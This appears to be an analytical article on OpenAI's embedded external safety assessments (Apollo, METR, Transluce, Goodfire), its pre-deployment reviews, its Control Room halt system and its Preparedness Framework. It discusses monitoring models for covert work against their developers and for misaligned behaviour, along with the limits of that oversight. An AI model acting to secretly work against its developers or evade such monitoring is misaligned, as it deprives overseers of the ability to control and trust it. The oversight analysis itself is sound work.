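On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI, matching a pledge by Anthropic. On 16 November, the company announced its first agreements, with four organisations, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It also presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary accord it signed in September that includes independent assessments of safety controls.

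| Assessor | What it examines | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, in training, testing and internal use | OpenAI chooses which employees it can interview |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date | The work covers one run, less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results about models kept in-house |
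| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training runs | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has the broadest brief. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. This right is valuable because it lets readers learn that a question went unanswered.

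The other agreements are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, and both sides intend a longer follow-up in early 2027. METR can set its own priorities within the selected run and will see saved checkpoints and monitoring records. That run may well be the one OpenAI held until 28 August, because the company described both in almost the same words. A second METR assessment, of the monitoring itself, depends on agreement about its scope.

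Critics mostly accept that the assessors are good but object to the terms they work under. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This matters for development limits because a breach inside the company would most likely come to light through an employee, and few employees would report one if OpenAI were involved in the conversation.

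Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident. Four months is much better than six days, but the researchers' experience is a reason to doubt that a small team can review everything it is given.

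OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded assessments yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. These answers are reasonable for a pilot, but they don't explain why Altman promised something else two months earlier. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalled asking his colleagues why assessors were negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in public.

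Zvi's objection in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* is the most relevant to the halt clause. He was glad the assessments were happening, but noticed that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR might see from its records when the large run stopped and restarted, but nobody has the job of asking whether it should have stopped sooner.

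### Reviews between stages

On 18 November, OpenAI described two safety reviews, one before internal deployment and another before release. Each assesses whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access.

OpenAI now regards research as a stage that needs especially tight control, for reasons that 日本時事新聞 summarised. Models in research haven't finished the safety training and reviews that a release requires. Researchers sometimes use them at a larger scale than customers do, as when OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. And a model in training takes huge numbers of actions that no person looks at individually. These reasons already applied when OpenAI wrote version 2 of the framework, whose testing rules mostly concern deployment.

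Moving a model into internal use requires separate tests of its alignment and of how easily staff can monitor it. This closes a gap in version 2, because even a research agent with modest hacking skills must now pass a review before employees can use it.

A model can become far more capable during the research stage without reaching a gate. The safety cases are supposed to cover that stage, at least for frontier RL runs. Together, the two processes would limit development at every stage without depending on a capability threshold. But OpenAI hasn't said what a model must show to pass a review, and "sufficient" is as open to interpretation here as it is in the framework.

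For most of 2026, OpenAI had a rule that could require it to halt development but no central system for tracking and stopping AI workloads. It announced such a system, Control Room, on 9 November. 日本時事新聞 reported that Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

### Has OpenAI rewritten the framework?

In August 2026, the press reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, for example in Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to better reflect future models and the environments they work in, but gave no date. It doesn't appear to have released a new version by early December 2026.

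OpenAI still uses version 2's thresholds. In November it rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity and High in the other two Tracked Categories. Its newer commitments are in blog posts and system cards, so it could stop requiring safety cases without breaking any rule in the Preparedness Framework. The SAG would not have to review that change the way it would review an amendment to version 2.

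OpenAI seems to have learned from being late with Astra. Alongside GPT-6.2, it disclosed that it was beginning to prepare for a model that crosses the Critical threshold in biology, and was working through four scenarios to decide what safeguards such a model would need. If it finishes in time, the halt clause won't stop development over biology either.
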